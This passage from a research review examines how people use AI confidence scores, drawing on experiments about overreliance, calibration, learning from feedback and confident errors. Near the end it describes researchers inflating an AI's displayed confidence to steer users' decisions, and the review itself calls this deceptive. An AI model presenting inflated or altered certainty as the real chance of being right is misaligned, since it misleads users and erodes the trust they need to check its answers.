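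In a second experiment, where feedback on accuracy was unavailable or costly, the confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate.

People may show this pattern because they use confidence as an effortless shortcut, or because they presume that an adviser is well calibrated until they see evidence to the contrary, as Tenney and her colleagues had proposed after experiments with eyewitness testimony. Both explanations predict that people will prefer a confident adviser when they don't know the adviser's record. They differ on how readily people will change their minds once they see that record, and the first experiment favours the presumption of calibration.

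However, that experiment made the adviser's record very easy to judge. A calibrated adviser who is 95% sure each time would be wrong five times in a row in only about one of every three million runs of five. Overconfidence is not so obvious in an AI that is off by ten points.

*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people inclined to reflective thinking regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. It also reports that people take variation in an adviser's confidence as a further sign of expertise. An AI that marks every answer 97% might therefore seem less expert to such users than one whose scores vary.

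### Measuring scrutiny itself

People may follow confident advice more often and still check it just as carefully, so agreement rates alone don't show whether checking has fallen. A radiologist might accept the AI's reading after studying the scan for ten minutes or after a glance, and both count as agreement. Better measures of scrutiny are the time people spend on a case, the information they open and the errors they catch. But someone may spend longer because they are confused, or open a document without reading it, and the number of errors caught depends on skill as well as effort.

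In the second experiment by Sah and colleagues, one such measure was people's interest in buying data on the adviser's past performance. They showed less interest when the adviser was more confident, which is close to what the third step predicts. It also means that people are less likely to look up the record that would expose an overconfident adviser. But the adviser was a fictional person, and looking up a record is different from checking the answer itself.

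Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, measured more directly how much people scrutinize an AI. They recruited 208 people online and showed each person eight claims from fact-checking websites, for example that a windmill never generates as much energy as went into building it. A language model had judged each claim true or false. Participants saw the model's verdict and a certainty percentage, and could open two evidence documents on the same screen. They then chose whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research.

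The certainty was an uncorrected score based on how evenly the model divided its probability between "true" and "false", not an estimate of the chance that the verdict was right. The windmill verdict had a certainty of 31%. If that had been its chance of being right, the opposite verdict would have been more likely to be right. Warren and colleagues also chose the claims so that right and wrong verdicts were equally common at high and low certainty, so within the experiment the score gave no information about which verdicts to trust.

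People used 62.6% of the high-certainty predictions and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones. The alternative was to do more research, so high certainty seems to have made people less inclined to check. But "do more research" was also the only option for people who had already decided that the AI was wrong. And the scores were the model's own rather than randomly assigned. If the model was less certain when the documents conflicted, people who read the same documents had their own reason to want more research. With only four claims at each level of certainty, the experiment can't separate the effect of the scores from that of the documents.

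The other measures give less support to the third step. People said they had used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, and this share did not depend on how certain the AI was. They said they had used its certainty in only 31%. Whether people used a prediction depended much more on whether it was correct than on the AI's certainty. They used 73.4% of correct predictions and 35.7% of wrong ones.

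Warren and colleagues also recorded which documents people opened. They compared these records across types of explanation, not levels of certainty, but the comparison is useful because they assigned the explanations at random. One group saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the certainty, and a third saw only the verdict and the certainty.

| Explanation shown | People who opened every document | Correct predictions used | Wrong predictions used |
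|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 57% | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 55% | 71.4% | 32.1% |

Far fewer people opened all the evidence when an explanation was on the screen, but the differences in the last two columns could easily be due to chance. An experiment can therefore show that people checked less without showing that they relied on the system inappropriately. Perhaps the explanations, which quoted or summarised the documents, gave people most of what they needed. A bare percentage contains none of that information, so people who skip the documents because of a high score go without it.

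In the same experiment, almost two-thirds of people opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the sources were links to outside pages. People clicked on those links no more than 28% of the time, and only about 7% of the time for one set of health questions. The tasks differed in other ways too, but the gap is what one would expect if even a small effort discourages people from checking.

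Tejeda Lemus and colleagues provide the closest evidence on the effect of showing a score at all. People first classified a noisy image themselves, then saw the AI's advice. The advice included the AI's confidence for 66 people and omitted it for the other 69. Showing confidence made people's odds of changing their answer 56% higher with the least accurate classifier and 41% higher with the middle one, but 30% lower with the most accurate. If any score simply made people accept advice with less thought, they should have changed their answers more often with all three. But changed answers don't show how carefully anyone looked at the images.

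### Answering before seeing the advice

If a confidence score discourages people from examining the case, one remedy is to make them examine it first. Warren and colleagues describe a method called cognitive forcing, in which the user sees the same input as the AI and must make a prediction before seeing the AI's output. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) reported in *To Trust or to Think* that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance. Their finding concerns reliance on AI advice in general and doesn't establish how much a confidence score reduces checking.

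In most experiments on confidence scores, including those with city photos, logic puzzles and noisy images, participants look at the problem before they see the score. This design prevents the behaviour that the argument predicts, which is skipping that first look because of the score. In ordinary use, the score usually appears with the answer, so these experiments may underestimate how much scores reduce checking.

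People who expect advice could still put less effort into their first answer. The 2025 experiment *As Confidence Aligns* partly tests this. Participants made predictions alone, then with an AI, then alone again, and always answered before seeing any advice. Li and colleagues found that the accuracy of people's own answers did not differ significantly between the three stages, so the prospect of advice doesn't seem to make answers worse when people have to answer first. The experiment can't show how much of this is due to answering first, because it had no group that saw the AI's answer from the start.

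### Self-confidence that moves towards the AI's

That experiment mainly tested whether the AI's confidence changes people's self-confidence, which they need to decide when to check an answer. Li and colleagues gave 270 people in the United States 40 profiles in each stage. Each profile listed a person's age, occupation and six other facts, and participants judged whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They stated their self-confidence with every answer.

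The study had six groups of 45 people, combining two feedback conditions with three AI roles. Half the participants learned after each task whether they had been right. In the middle stage, the AI either advised the person, who made the final decision; acted as a partner, with the more confident of the two deciding; or made every decision while the person watched. The AI was right on 80% of the tasks and its average confidence was 80.4%, so it was close to calibrated. People alone were right about 64% of the time.

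Li and colleagues calculated the gap between a person's average self-confidence at each stage and the AI's 80.4%. The table gives the change in that gap since the first stage, in standard deviations.

| | While working with the AI | Afterwards, working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.42 | −0.30 |
| Without feedback | −0.53 | −0.41 |
| With feedback | −0.32 | −0.18 (not significant) |

The gap narrowed in both later stages, though less with feedback. The AI's role made no significant difference, and even people who only watched it decide were affected. Since their accuracy had not changed, they had no good reason to feel more confident. During the middle stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so any move towards its confidence level made them more overconfident. In the first stage, more accurate people were slightly more confident, with a correlation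 of 0.17, but this correlation was not detectable in the later stages.

The evidence that the score caused the shift is weaker than it looks, because every participant saw an AI with the same average confidence, and no group worked with an AI that showed no scores or did all 120 tasks alone. Practice, or simply working with an AI, could have raised people's self-confidence. However, Li and colleagues point out that some people who started out more confident than the AI became less confident, which a general boost to confidence would not explain. Randomly assigning people to AIs with different average confidence would be a stronger test.

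Among people who had the AI as an adviser, those with worse-calibrated self-confidence rejected more of its right advice (a correlation of 0.34) and accepted less of its wrong advice (−0.23). Confidence picked up from the AI seems to make people keep their own answers rather than defer to the AI. They might also re-examine those answers less, but the experiment did not measure that. This AI was already nearly calibrated, so correcting a score would not necessarily prevent the problem.

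### Experts who paid little attention to the scores

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, May 2026) found that AI confidence scores were not a strong predictor of whether trivia teams switched their answers. The researchers organised two tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams and chose AI teammates from 16 systems. On one type of question, teams agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AIs with confidence scores and explanations, and then made a final decision. The researchers recorded 1,440 of these decisions.

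One of the researchers also watched videos of the games and noted the reasons teams gave when they revised an answer with the AIs' help. Teams cited agreement between AIs for 54.8% of these decisions, their own knowledge for 35.0%, and confidence scores for 2.2%, about half as often as explanations. In one case, an AI with 95% confidence backed the team's own answer and another with 80% confidence disagreed. The players read both explanations, switched because they trusted the second AI's citation more, and were right.

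They had good reason to disregard the scores. Each AI produced its confidence score in its own way, and when humans and AIs disagreed, choosing the answer with the highest score was hardly better than chance. The players could also watch the AIs succeed and fail. Early in one question, an AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the answer was Christ, and its team immediately barred it from answering such questions for the rest of the game. Over the tournament, teams improved from 27.1% to 75.0% correct when choosing between AIs that disagreed. As in the weight-guessing experiment, people who could see the AI's track record relied on more than confidence.

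The results are observational, and the list of reasons covers only what players said aloud. People are sometimes unaware of what sways them, which is why Sah and colleagues included a behavioural measure of influence in their own study. The weak link between confidence and switching is therefore better evidence than the 2.2%, but it could also be distorted if, for example, AIs gave high scores mainly on questions that teams could already answer.

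More importantly, the players did not always examine answers carefully when they set the score aside. Agreement between AIs is also a heuristic cue, and when one AI repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt an available right answer 64.5% of the time. The study counts against the idea that confidence scores are an especially powerful cue, at least for experts who get feedback, but not against the broader worry that people rely on cues instead of checking.

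### When skipping the check is reasonable

The strongest objection to this argument is that people often should follow an AI without checking. In Gor and colleagues' tournaments, teams that had no answer or were unsure adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was right in 73.4% of those cases. The teams' own first answers were right on 42.8% of all questions, and presumably less often when they were unsure. They had no documents to consult and little knowledge to add, so refusing the advice would have lost them far more points than it saved.

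A simple rule makes the objection precise. Let q be the chance that the answer is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal the mistake, L the cost of acting on a wrong answer and k the cost of the check. A check is worth making when

q × d × L > k

Suppose a check takes one minute and finds half of all mistakes, and a mistake takes 20 minutes to fix. If the AI shows 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time, a check saves 0.05 × 0.5 × 20 = 0.5 minutes on average, less than the minute it takes, so the user is right to skip it. If the AI shows 95% but is right only 80% of the time, a check saves two minutes on average, and a user who believes the score will wrongly skip it. Reduced checking then leads to inappropriate reliance, and correcting the score would solve the problem.

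Correcting the scores doesn't fully solve the problem, because whether to check also depends on how harmful a mistake would be and how easily a check would find it, and a confidence score includes neither. If missing a tumour is a thousand times worse than taking a second look, a doctor should take that look even at a corrected score of 99%. A doctor who skips the second look whenever the score is high will check too little, however accurate the score is. The evidence that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy applies to corrected scores as much as to uncorrected ones, but it is not known how often they skip checks just because a score is high.

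Besides catching individual mistakes, checks show whether the score is still accurate. Suppose a system used to be right on 95% of the answers it marked 95%, but is now right on only 85%. A user who checks 100 of those answers should find about 15 mistakes instead of the expected 5, a difference that is hard to miss. A user who trusts the score and checks only five has a 44% chance of finding no mistakes. To notice the change, users would have to keep checking some high-score answers even when no single check seems worth the effort.

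## The case that uncorrected scores still carry useful information

Confidence scores can help a person decide which answers to follow or check, even if every score is off, because they can still show which answers are more likely to be right. If an AI scores every answer 20 points too high, an answer at 90% is still more likely to be right than one at 70%, and hiding the scores would keep the person from telling the two apart. In the earlier 100-case example, inflated scores raised the number of right decisions from 57 to 67 for a person who would otherwise have accepted every answer.

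This defence of uncorrected scores holds only if the scores discriminate between right and wrong answers and users learn roughly how often answers with a given score are right. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why the second condition matters. A decision-maker who knows exactly how the AI's predictions relate to the truth benefits whenever those predictions add information the person doesn't already have. Without that knowledge, it is much harder to find a way of using the AI that is guaranteed to do better than ignoring it.

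### How much discrimination is worth

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) worked out how accurate a person could become by making the best possible use of an AI's scores. They call discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity". In their simplest model, a person is right with probability h on every case and an AI is right with probability θ. The model puts the scores on the log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes L(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). On that scale, the scores for right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, and d is the distance between their centres in standard deviations.

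The best policy is to follow the AI above a certain score, the switch-point, and to keep one's own answer below it. At the switch-point, the AI is exactly as likely to be right as the person. The expected accuracy is

accuracy = h × [θ × Φ(r) + (1 − θ) × Φ(r + d)] + θ × [1 − Φ(r)]

with r = (L(h) − L(θ)) / d − d / 2

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Φ(r) is the share of the AI's right answers that score below the switch-point, and Φ(r + d) is the share of its wrong answers that do.

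If a person is right 55% of the time and an AI is right 66% of the time, with confidence scores that have an AUC of 0.89 (a d of about 1.7), then 13% of the AI's right answers and 73% of its wrong ones fall below the switch-point. Out of 100 cases, the person keeps their own answer on the roughly 33 below that point and gets 18 of them right. They follow the AI on the other 67, where it is right about 58 times. Together they get 76 right, ten more than the AI alone.

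The formula does not include calibration. Adding the same amount to every score's log-odds moves both bell curves and the switch-point together, so d and the accuracy stay the same. Overconfident scores are then as useful as calibrated ones, as long as the person knows where the switch-point has moved.

Li and Steyvers tested the effect of discrimination in an experiment with 110 people, who watched coloured dots for three seconds and judged which colour was most common. They gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and score, could revise their own, and then learned the correct answer. Each person did this 100 times with one of five AIs. The last column below applies the formula to a person who is right 55% of the time, the average for participants before they saw any advice.

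| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

With the AI's accuracy fixed at 66%, better discrimination alone raised people's final accuracy from 67% to 78%. The AI that was right only 55% of the time but had an AUC of 0.99 helped people significantly more than the three AIs that were more accurate but had lower AUCs. Two groups did slightly better than the formula. This was possible because the formula treats all cases as equally hard for the person, while people have some idea of which ones they know.

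The experiment shows that people can use a score's discrimination, but it did not vary calibration separately, and participants could learn what the scores meant from a hundred outcomes.

### Scores compared with no scores

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested whether showing a score is better than hiding it. They recruited 72 people online to judge from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, as in *As Confidence Aligns*. Half the participants saw the AI's confidence score and half did not. The scores came straight from the model, but Zhang and colleagues found that they matched the actual frequencies very well. The study therefore compares uncorrected scores with no scores in the case most favourable to the scores.

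Participants first practised on 20 profiles, then judged 40 more. They made their own prediction, saw the information about the AI, and chose between its prediction and their own. They learned the right answer every time, and gained five cents for a right decision or lost two cents for a wrong decision. The profiles were spread evenly over five bands of AI confidence from 50% to 100%, so low-confidence predictions were as common as high-confidence ones.

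People trusted the AI more when it showed higher confidence scores. Zhang and colleagues measured how often participants chose the AI's prediction over their own. Without scores, that rate hardly changed with the AI's confidence, so people could not tell which predictions were less reliable. With scores, they chose the AI's prediction much more often when its confidence was above 80%, and seemingly a little less often when it was below 60%. The pattern was the same for participants who had to choose whether to let the AI decide before seeing its prediction. In a follow-up with nine people, a chart of how each fact in the profile had contributed to the prediction had no such effect.

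Yet the final decisions were no more accurate with scores than without. Zhang and colleagues had expected people to do better than the AI on low-score cases by using their own judgement. But people were right on 65% of profiles and the AI on 75%, and the AI was more accurate in every confidence band, though by less in the low ones. Cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. A low score correctly indicated that the AI might be wrong, but people's own answers in those cases were no better.

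When the AI's score was high, following it would have helped most, but people seldom disagreed with it. Suppose they disagree on 14 of 100 high-score cases and the AI is right on 12 of those. If seeing the score leads people to switch to the AI's answer in 70% of the disagreements instead of 50%, they gain only two right answers. *Why not both?* (2023) likewise found that people benefited from a model mainly where they were unsure and its confidence was high, and such cases may be rare.

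With 36 people in each group, the experiment had at best an even chance of detecting an improvement as small as three points, because luck alone makes a person's result on 40 such questions vary by six or seven points. The experiment rules out a large benefit from these scores on this task, but a modest benefit is still possible.

Two later experiments repeated the comparison. In one, *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) gave 94 people the same kind of income task, and again scores made no significant difference to accuracy. People who saw the calibrated scores accepted less wrong advice but rejected more right advice. The AI was right on 15 of the 20 profiles, so a one-point rise in underreliance lost as many right answers as a three-point fall in overreliance gained. Ma and colleagues suggest that the scores made people aware of the AI's uncertainty and so reduced their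 reliance on it generally.

Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, ran the largest of the three experiments, with 445 people and three tasks: predicting income, credit risk and whether a student would pass. People who saw the AI's prediction with its uncertainty were slightly more accurate than people who saw the prediction alone, though the difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). Decision times did not differ significantly, so there was no sign that the scores led people to rush. However, as in the other two experiments, the scores were unusually good. Marusich and colleagues had checked their uncertainty estimates against the true answers for the same cases, which they stress a working system could not do.

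A scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found only two studies of what happens when a diagnostic AI conveys its certainty. In one, certainty information improved diagnoses overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI conveyed that it was highly certain. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), on breast cancer care, reports that low AI confidence reduced agreement with the system and made diagnosis take longer. A score with good discrimination should encourage clinicians to spend extra time on doubtful cases, and this doesn't depend on the exact percentage.

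### Learning what the numbers mean

None of these experiments tested whether people can use a very inaccurate score. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this in *Learning to Trust* by asking 200 people to work out from experience alone when to believe an AI.

In each of 50 rounds, participants again watched moving dots, then saw the AI's answer and its score, and judged whether the AI was right. Every colour had the same number of dots, so watching them didn't help. The AI was right half the time. After each judgement, participants learned whether they had been correct and earned a cent if they had.

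Li and Steyvers randomly assigned people to see one of four kinds of confidence score. In the standard condition, scores centred on about 73% for right answers and 27% for wrong ones. The overconfident scores centred on 88% and 50%, and the underconfident ones on 50% and 12%. The reversed scores swapped the standard ones, so wrong answers tended to get the higher scores.

| Scores | Accuracy, first 10 trials | Accuracy, last 10 trials |
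|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end of the trials, people with overconfident or underconfident scores judged the AI as well as people with standard ones. The overconfident scores at first led people to believe 62% of the AI's wrong answers, but only 19% over the last ten trials. Without any score, people could have expected to be right at most half the time, so even badly scaled scores were far better than none.

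People had much more trouble with reversed scores. In the group that saw them, 44% of people did not get above 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. People can apparently adjust for scores that are too high or too low more easily than they can stop assuming that higher means better.

### How the learning works

Li and Steyvers explained these results with a model that has two parts: a curve for what a person believes a score means, and a rule for revising that curve after each outcome. Let c be the AI's stated confidence and v the person's belief that the AI is right. The curve is

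log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

It is called a linear-in-log-odds model because it is a straight line on the log-odds scale. Baseline trust, b, raises or lowers the person's belief at every score. Sensitivity, w, is how strongly their belief responds to the score. When w = 0, the person ignores the score, and when w is negative, a higher score lowers their belief. When b = 0 and w = 1, their belief equals the score.

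After each trial, g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the person updates both numbers in proportion to their surprise, g − v:

new b = b + α_b × (g − v)

new w = w + α_w × (g − v) × log(c / (1 − c))

The learning rates α_b and α_w set the size of each step. Psychologists call this kind of error-driven updating the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

The model estimates that participants began with b at about 0.60 and w at about 0.69, which means they believed an AI reporting 50% confidence was right 65% of the time. Suppose such a person sees a score of 90%, whose log-odds are 2.2. The curve gives 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.2 = 2.12, a belief of 89%. The AI then turns out to be wrong, so the surprise is −0.89. In the overconfident group, the typical learning rates after an error were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w. The updates are

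new b = 0.60 − 0.46 × 0.89 = 0.19

new w = 0.69 − 0.05 × 0.89 × 2.2 = 0.59

The next time this person sees an answer marked 90%, they put its chance of being correct at 82% instead of 89%. Their estimate for an answer marked 50% also falls, from 65% to 55%, because most of the change is in their baseline trust, which affects how they read every score.

Over 50 trials, b in the overconfident group fell to −1.9 while w rose to nearly 3. By the end, people treated a score of 50% as a sign that the AI was almost certainly wrong, and 90% as a sign that it was almost certainly right. In the reversed group, those who learned ended with a clearly negative w. The rest ended with a w close to zero, meaning they had stopped relying on the score but had not discovered that they could use it in reverse.

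The model's predictions matched 75% of individual decisions. It uses one curve per person across all cases, so it can describe how people adjust to an AI that is overconfident everywhere, but not to one whose errors differ between types of cases.

### Why the laboratory task was easier than most

The scores in this experiment separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Someone who knew the pattern could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time, which corresponds to an AUC above 0.99. The standard scores were also uncalibrated, since answers marked 60% were right about 96% of the time. Most real scores are less informative. If an AI were right half the time and its scores had an AUC of 0.76, like those of one AI in the 2025 experiment, even someone who used the scores perfectly would judge it correctly in only 69% of cases. People would gain less from learning the pattern,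 and each outcome would give them less evidence of how useful the score is.

Participants also had only the score and the feedback to go on, so the experiment did not test how people weigh a score against other evidence, as a doctor must. They didn't have to find the right answer themselves either. Recognising that an AI is probably wrong doesn't help much if one has no better answer, which was the difficulty in the income experiment.

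Li and Steyvers acknowledge that learning would probably be harder with delayed or missing feedback, and that a single session can't show whether people remember what they learned. The experiment is good evidence that people can adjust for a uniform error in the score, but it doesn't show how many do so at work.

### What confident errors cost

People who learn from an AI's mistakes are also misled by some of them, and the damage can last after the mistakes stop. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) measured this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. People saw 60 questions with an AI's answers and confidence scores. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to ten cents on that judgement, and immediately learned the result. The questions had invented premises, so nobody could know the answers or look them up.

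For a control group, the AI was right 70% of the time, and its right answers mostly had higher scores than its wrong ones. Another group saw ten questions like these, then five wrong answers with scores between 70% and 100%, then 45 more questions like the first ten. This group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group. Five right answers with very low scores also reduced bets, but by less.

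Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors. Earnings are counted from the 19th question.

| Confident errors | Average bet, to question 40 | Right judgements, to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Right judgements, after question 40 | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 92% | 6.8¢ | 92% | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 87% | 6.4¢ | 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 84% | 5.9¢ | 82% | 193¢ |
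| 5 | 5.4¢ | 86% | 5.3¢ | 90% | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 80% | 5.5¢ | 86% | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 72% | 5.8¢ | 84% | 118¢ |

After question 40, people who had seen five confident errors judged the AI's answers almost as well as people who had seen none. They could use the scores again, but they still bet about a fifth less. This caution reduced their earnings, because a winning bet gained as much as a losing bet lost, and anyone who was right 90% of the time would have earned most by betting the full ten cents.

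Distrust also spread to other kinds of questions. When the AI made confident errors only on mathematics or only on trivia, bets later fell by 0.94 cents on the affected type and by 0.53 cents on the other. Similarly, a hospital AI that is overconfident on one kind of scan might lose doctors' trust on scans it reads well.

These results weaken the claim that people can safely learn for themselves how reliable a score is, but they do not show that hiding scores would be better. Everyone in the game saw scores, and five wrong answers in a row might have damaged trust even without them. The errors were also unusually clustered, whereas a real system's confident mistakes would be scattered among its right answers.

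### Learning from outcomes at work

Participants in both learning experiments found out the truth within seconds. Some jobs also give quick feedback. A forecaster who predicts rain for tomorrow knows by the next evening whether it rained. But many people who use AI advice wait much longer, and the outcomes they eventually see depend on their decisions.

When outcomes become known only after someone follows the advice, experience can correct too much trust more easily than too little. Suppose a bank lends only to applicants whom a program gives more than a 70% chance of repaying. If the program gives one group a 90% chance and only 75% of them repay, the bank discovers within a few years that the score is too high. If it gives another group a 55% chance when 80% of them would repay, the bank rejects them all and never sees the repayments that would show that the score is too low.

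What users have learned about an AI's scores can also go out of date. Zhang and colleagues point to earlier work suggesting that frequent updates to an AI may lead people to accept or reject its advice at the wrong times, even when the updates make it more accurate. Correcting the scores is one such update. A user who has learned to read 90% as 70% may keep subtracting 20 points after the correction, and would then read a corrected 70% as 50%.

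## The case for fitting scores to the person who reads them

A confidence score can exactly match how often an AI is right and still lead people to poor decisions if they misread it. Someone who treats 75% as little better than a guess will reject advice they should have taken, and correcting the score can't help because it is already accurate. Some researchers therefore argue that developers should choose the displayed score for its effect on people's final decisions, even if it no longer matches how often the AI is right.

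Fitting a score to its readers begins with correcting it. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, point out that a designer can't work out which number would help without knowing how often the AI is right at each score. If the scores are badly calibrated, the designer has to calibrate them first and then adjust the result for the reader. Arguing for fitted scores is therefore different from defending a model's uncorrected scores, which take no account of who will read them and would suit a given group of readers only by luck. The test of fitted scores is whether people make better decisions with a deliberately altered score than with a corrected one.

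### Inflated scores and better decisions

Vodrahalli and colleagues used four tasks, each with 32 questions that had two possible answers. People judged which period a painting came from, which city a photograph showed, whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, or how much someone earned. They answered by moving a pointer along a scale, with one answer at each end and complete uncertainty in the middle. They then saw the AI's advice marked on the same scale and could move their pointer, but they never learned which answers were right.

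The "AI" was really the average of answers that earlier participants had given without advice. Its expected calibration error across the four tasks was 7.4%, so Vodrahalli and colleagues consider it roughly calibrated. The table shows how people performed with this unaltered advice.

| Task | People alone | People after advice | Advice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% |
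| Cities | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% |
| Income | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% |

On every task, people would have got more answers right by copying the advice. They moved their pointer only about half the time.

Vodrahalli and colleagues wanted to find scores that people would use better, so they first built a model of how people respond to advice. In the first stage, activation, a person decides whether to change their answer. In the second, integration, a person who has decided to change it settles on how much. A small neural network predicts each stage from the person's first answer, the advice, whether the two agree, and personal details such as age and education. On people whose data was not used in training, the first network predicted who would change their answer with an AUC above 0.81, and the second explained 73% of the variation in how much they changed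 it.

The next step was a formula for altering the score. Let A be the advice on the log-odds scale, positive for one answer and negative for the other. The screen shows

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−sign(A) × (α × |A| + β)))

When α = 1 and β = 0, the score is unchanged. A larger α stretches the scores towards the ends of the scale, and β sets a minimum confidence. If both are 1, advice at 51% appears as 74%, 60% as 80%, and 90% as 96%. The formula never changes which answer the AI recommends or how its answers rank by confidence, so the score loses calibration but not discrimination.

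Vodrahalli and colleagues then searched for the α and β that would give the best final answers according to their model of human behaviour. The β they found was large, so the fitted scores are well above the middle of the scale even for the most doubtful advice. The model predicted that these scores would raise final accuracy by 1.9 points.

Vodrahalli and colleagues tested the fitted scores on 50 new people in the United States for each task, showing each person either the original advice or the inflated version. Inflation increased the benefit of advice on nearly all the tasks, with the largest increases on paintings and cities. They then used the formula, without refitting it, on people in the United Kingdom. Final accuracy with inflated scores was 8.5 points higher on paintings, 1.7 on cities, and 5.2 overall. Across both countries, the improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

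The size of the British gain is uncertain. Only about 25 people saw each version of each task, and the figures compare final accuracy without subtracting any difference between the groups before the advice. In a follow-up with groups of about that size, accuracy before the advice differed by as much as seven points.

### Why inflation helped on these tasks

Inflated confidence makes people switch to the AI's answer more often, which helps when most of those switches are improvements. On the paintings, people alone were right 64% of the time and the advice was right 90% of the time. If people's errors were unrelated to the advice's errors, only the advice would be right in about 33 of every 100 answers, and only the person in about 6. But the advice was an average of people's answers, so it was usually wrong on paintings that most people also got wrong. The person was therefore probably the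 only one right in even fewer than 6.

The AI and the people were more evenly matched in the experiment with photographs of three cities, where inflating the AI's confidence scores by ten points reduced the gain from advice. The AI was right 70% of the time and people 65%, so by the same arithmetic only the AI would be right on about 24 photographs in 100 and only the person on about 20. The later version of that paper, *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), concludes that overconfident and underconfident scores both invariably hinder collaboration. "Invariably" is too strong given the painting results, but the two experiments are compatible, because inflated scores can help people who underuse a much better adviser and harm people who are about as good as the adviser.

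A follow-up on the painting task shows that the particular confidence scores mattered little. Vodrahalli and colleagues randomly gave 100 people one of four versions of the advice. Two versions displayed the same confidence for every answer, moderate in one and close to certainty in the other. After adjustment for differences in people's first answers, the original advice raised accuracy by 19.0 points, the fitted scores by 28.5, the constant high score by 29.1 and the constant moderate score by 26.5.

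A constant score can't help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice, yet it worked about as well as the fitted scores. The benefit on this task therefore seems to have come from getting people to follow the advice more, rather than from helping them choose when to follow it. Following the advice more reduces underreliance and can be an improvement overall, but it would be a poor way to achieve appropriate reliance on an AI that makes more mistakes.

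Part of the benefit may also have come from correcting people's impression that the advice was less accurate than it was. Vodrahalli and colleagues told people that the advice was about 80% accurate, but it was right more often than that on paintings and cities, the two tasks with the largest gains. The scores on those tasks may also have been too low, because averaging many people's answers tends to pull the result towards the middle of the scale. The published calibration error covers all four tasks together, so it doesn't show whether the painting scores were underconfident. If they were, inflating them was partly an ordinary calibration correction.

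Vodrahalli and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that does not depend on these details. Suppose someone is right 70% of the time and knows it, but follows the AI only when its score is at least ten points above their own confidence. On cases where the AI is right 75% of the time, they would keep their own answer if they saw a corrected score of 75%. If they saw 81% instead, they would follow the AI, and their accuracy would rise from 70% to 75%.

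The best adjustment can also be downward. Another person with the same skill might follow any AI whose score is no more than ten points below their own self-confidence. On cases where the AI is right 65% of the time, a displayed score of 59% would stop them from abandoning their own, more accurate judgement. A single formula for all users can't give these two people the opposite adjustments they need. Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted one formula to the average participant, and they say practical use would require a more reliable model of individual behaviour.

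### Whether a fitted score deceives

Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that the AI in their experiments "can mislead the user". They say their methods are not currently suitable for practical use and that they wanted to show why designers should take human behaviour into account. They also suggest seeing the altered score as a nudge, since people who see a score of 70% may not fully grasp what it implies.

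If people who see 75% act as though the chance were 65%, showing them a larger number might give them a more accurate belief than showing the true one. On this view, honesty depends on what people end up believing rather than on the number displayed. But the experiments recorded how people moved a pointer, which doesn't show what they took the score to mean. The formula also treats everyone the same, so someone who reads percentages correctly would come away with a false belief.

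People also use scores for more than choosing between two answers. A doctor may use the score to decide whether to order another test, or may share the score with a patient. A display that never falls below 73% hides the cases in which the AI is almost guessing, which are often the ones most worth checking. Inflated scores that improve the choice between two answers could therefore make later decisions worse.

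The benefit might not last, either. In the experiment on learning from experience, people saw the outcome after each judgement and adjusted to overconfident scores within 50 rounds. Users who found out that 96% meant 90% would probably discount the scores, and a designer could restore the effect only by inflating them further. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that they treated people's behaviour as fixed, and their participants had no feedback that could have exposed the inflation.

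If a screen presents a number as the chance that an answer is right, inflating that number is deceptive, even if it helps people make better decisions. A designer could avoid the deception by labelling the altered number as the strength of a recommendation and leaving the real probability available. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test whether people would respond the same way to a number with that label.

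### A calibrated score that people cannot use well

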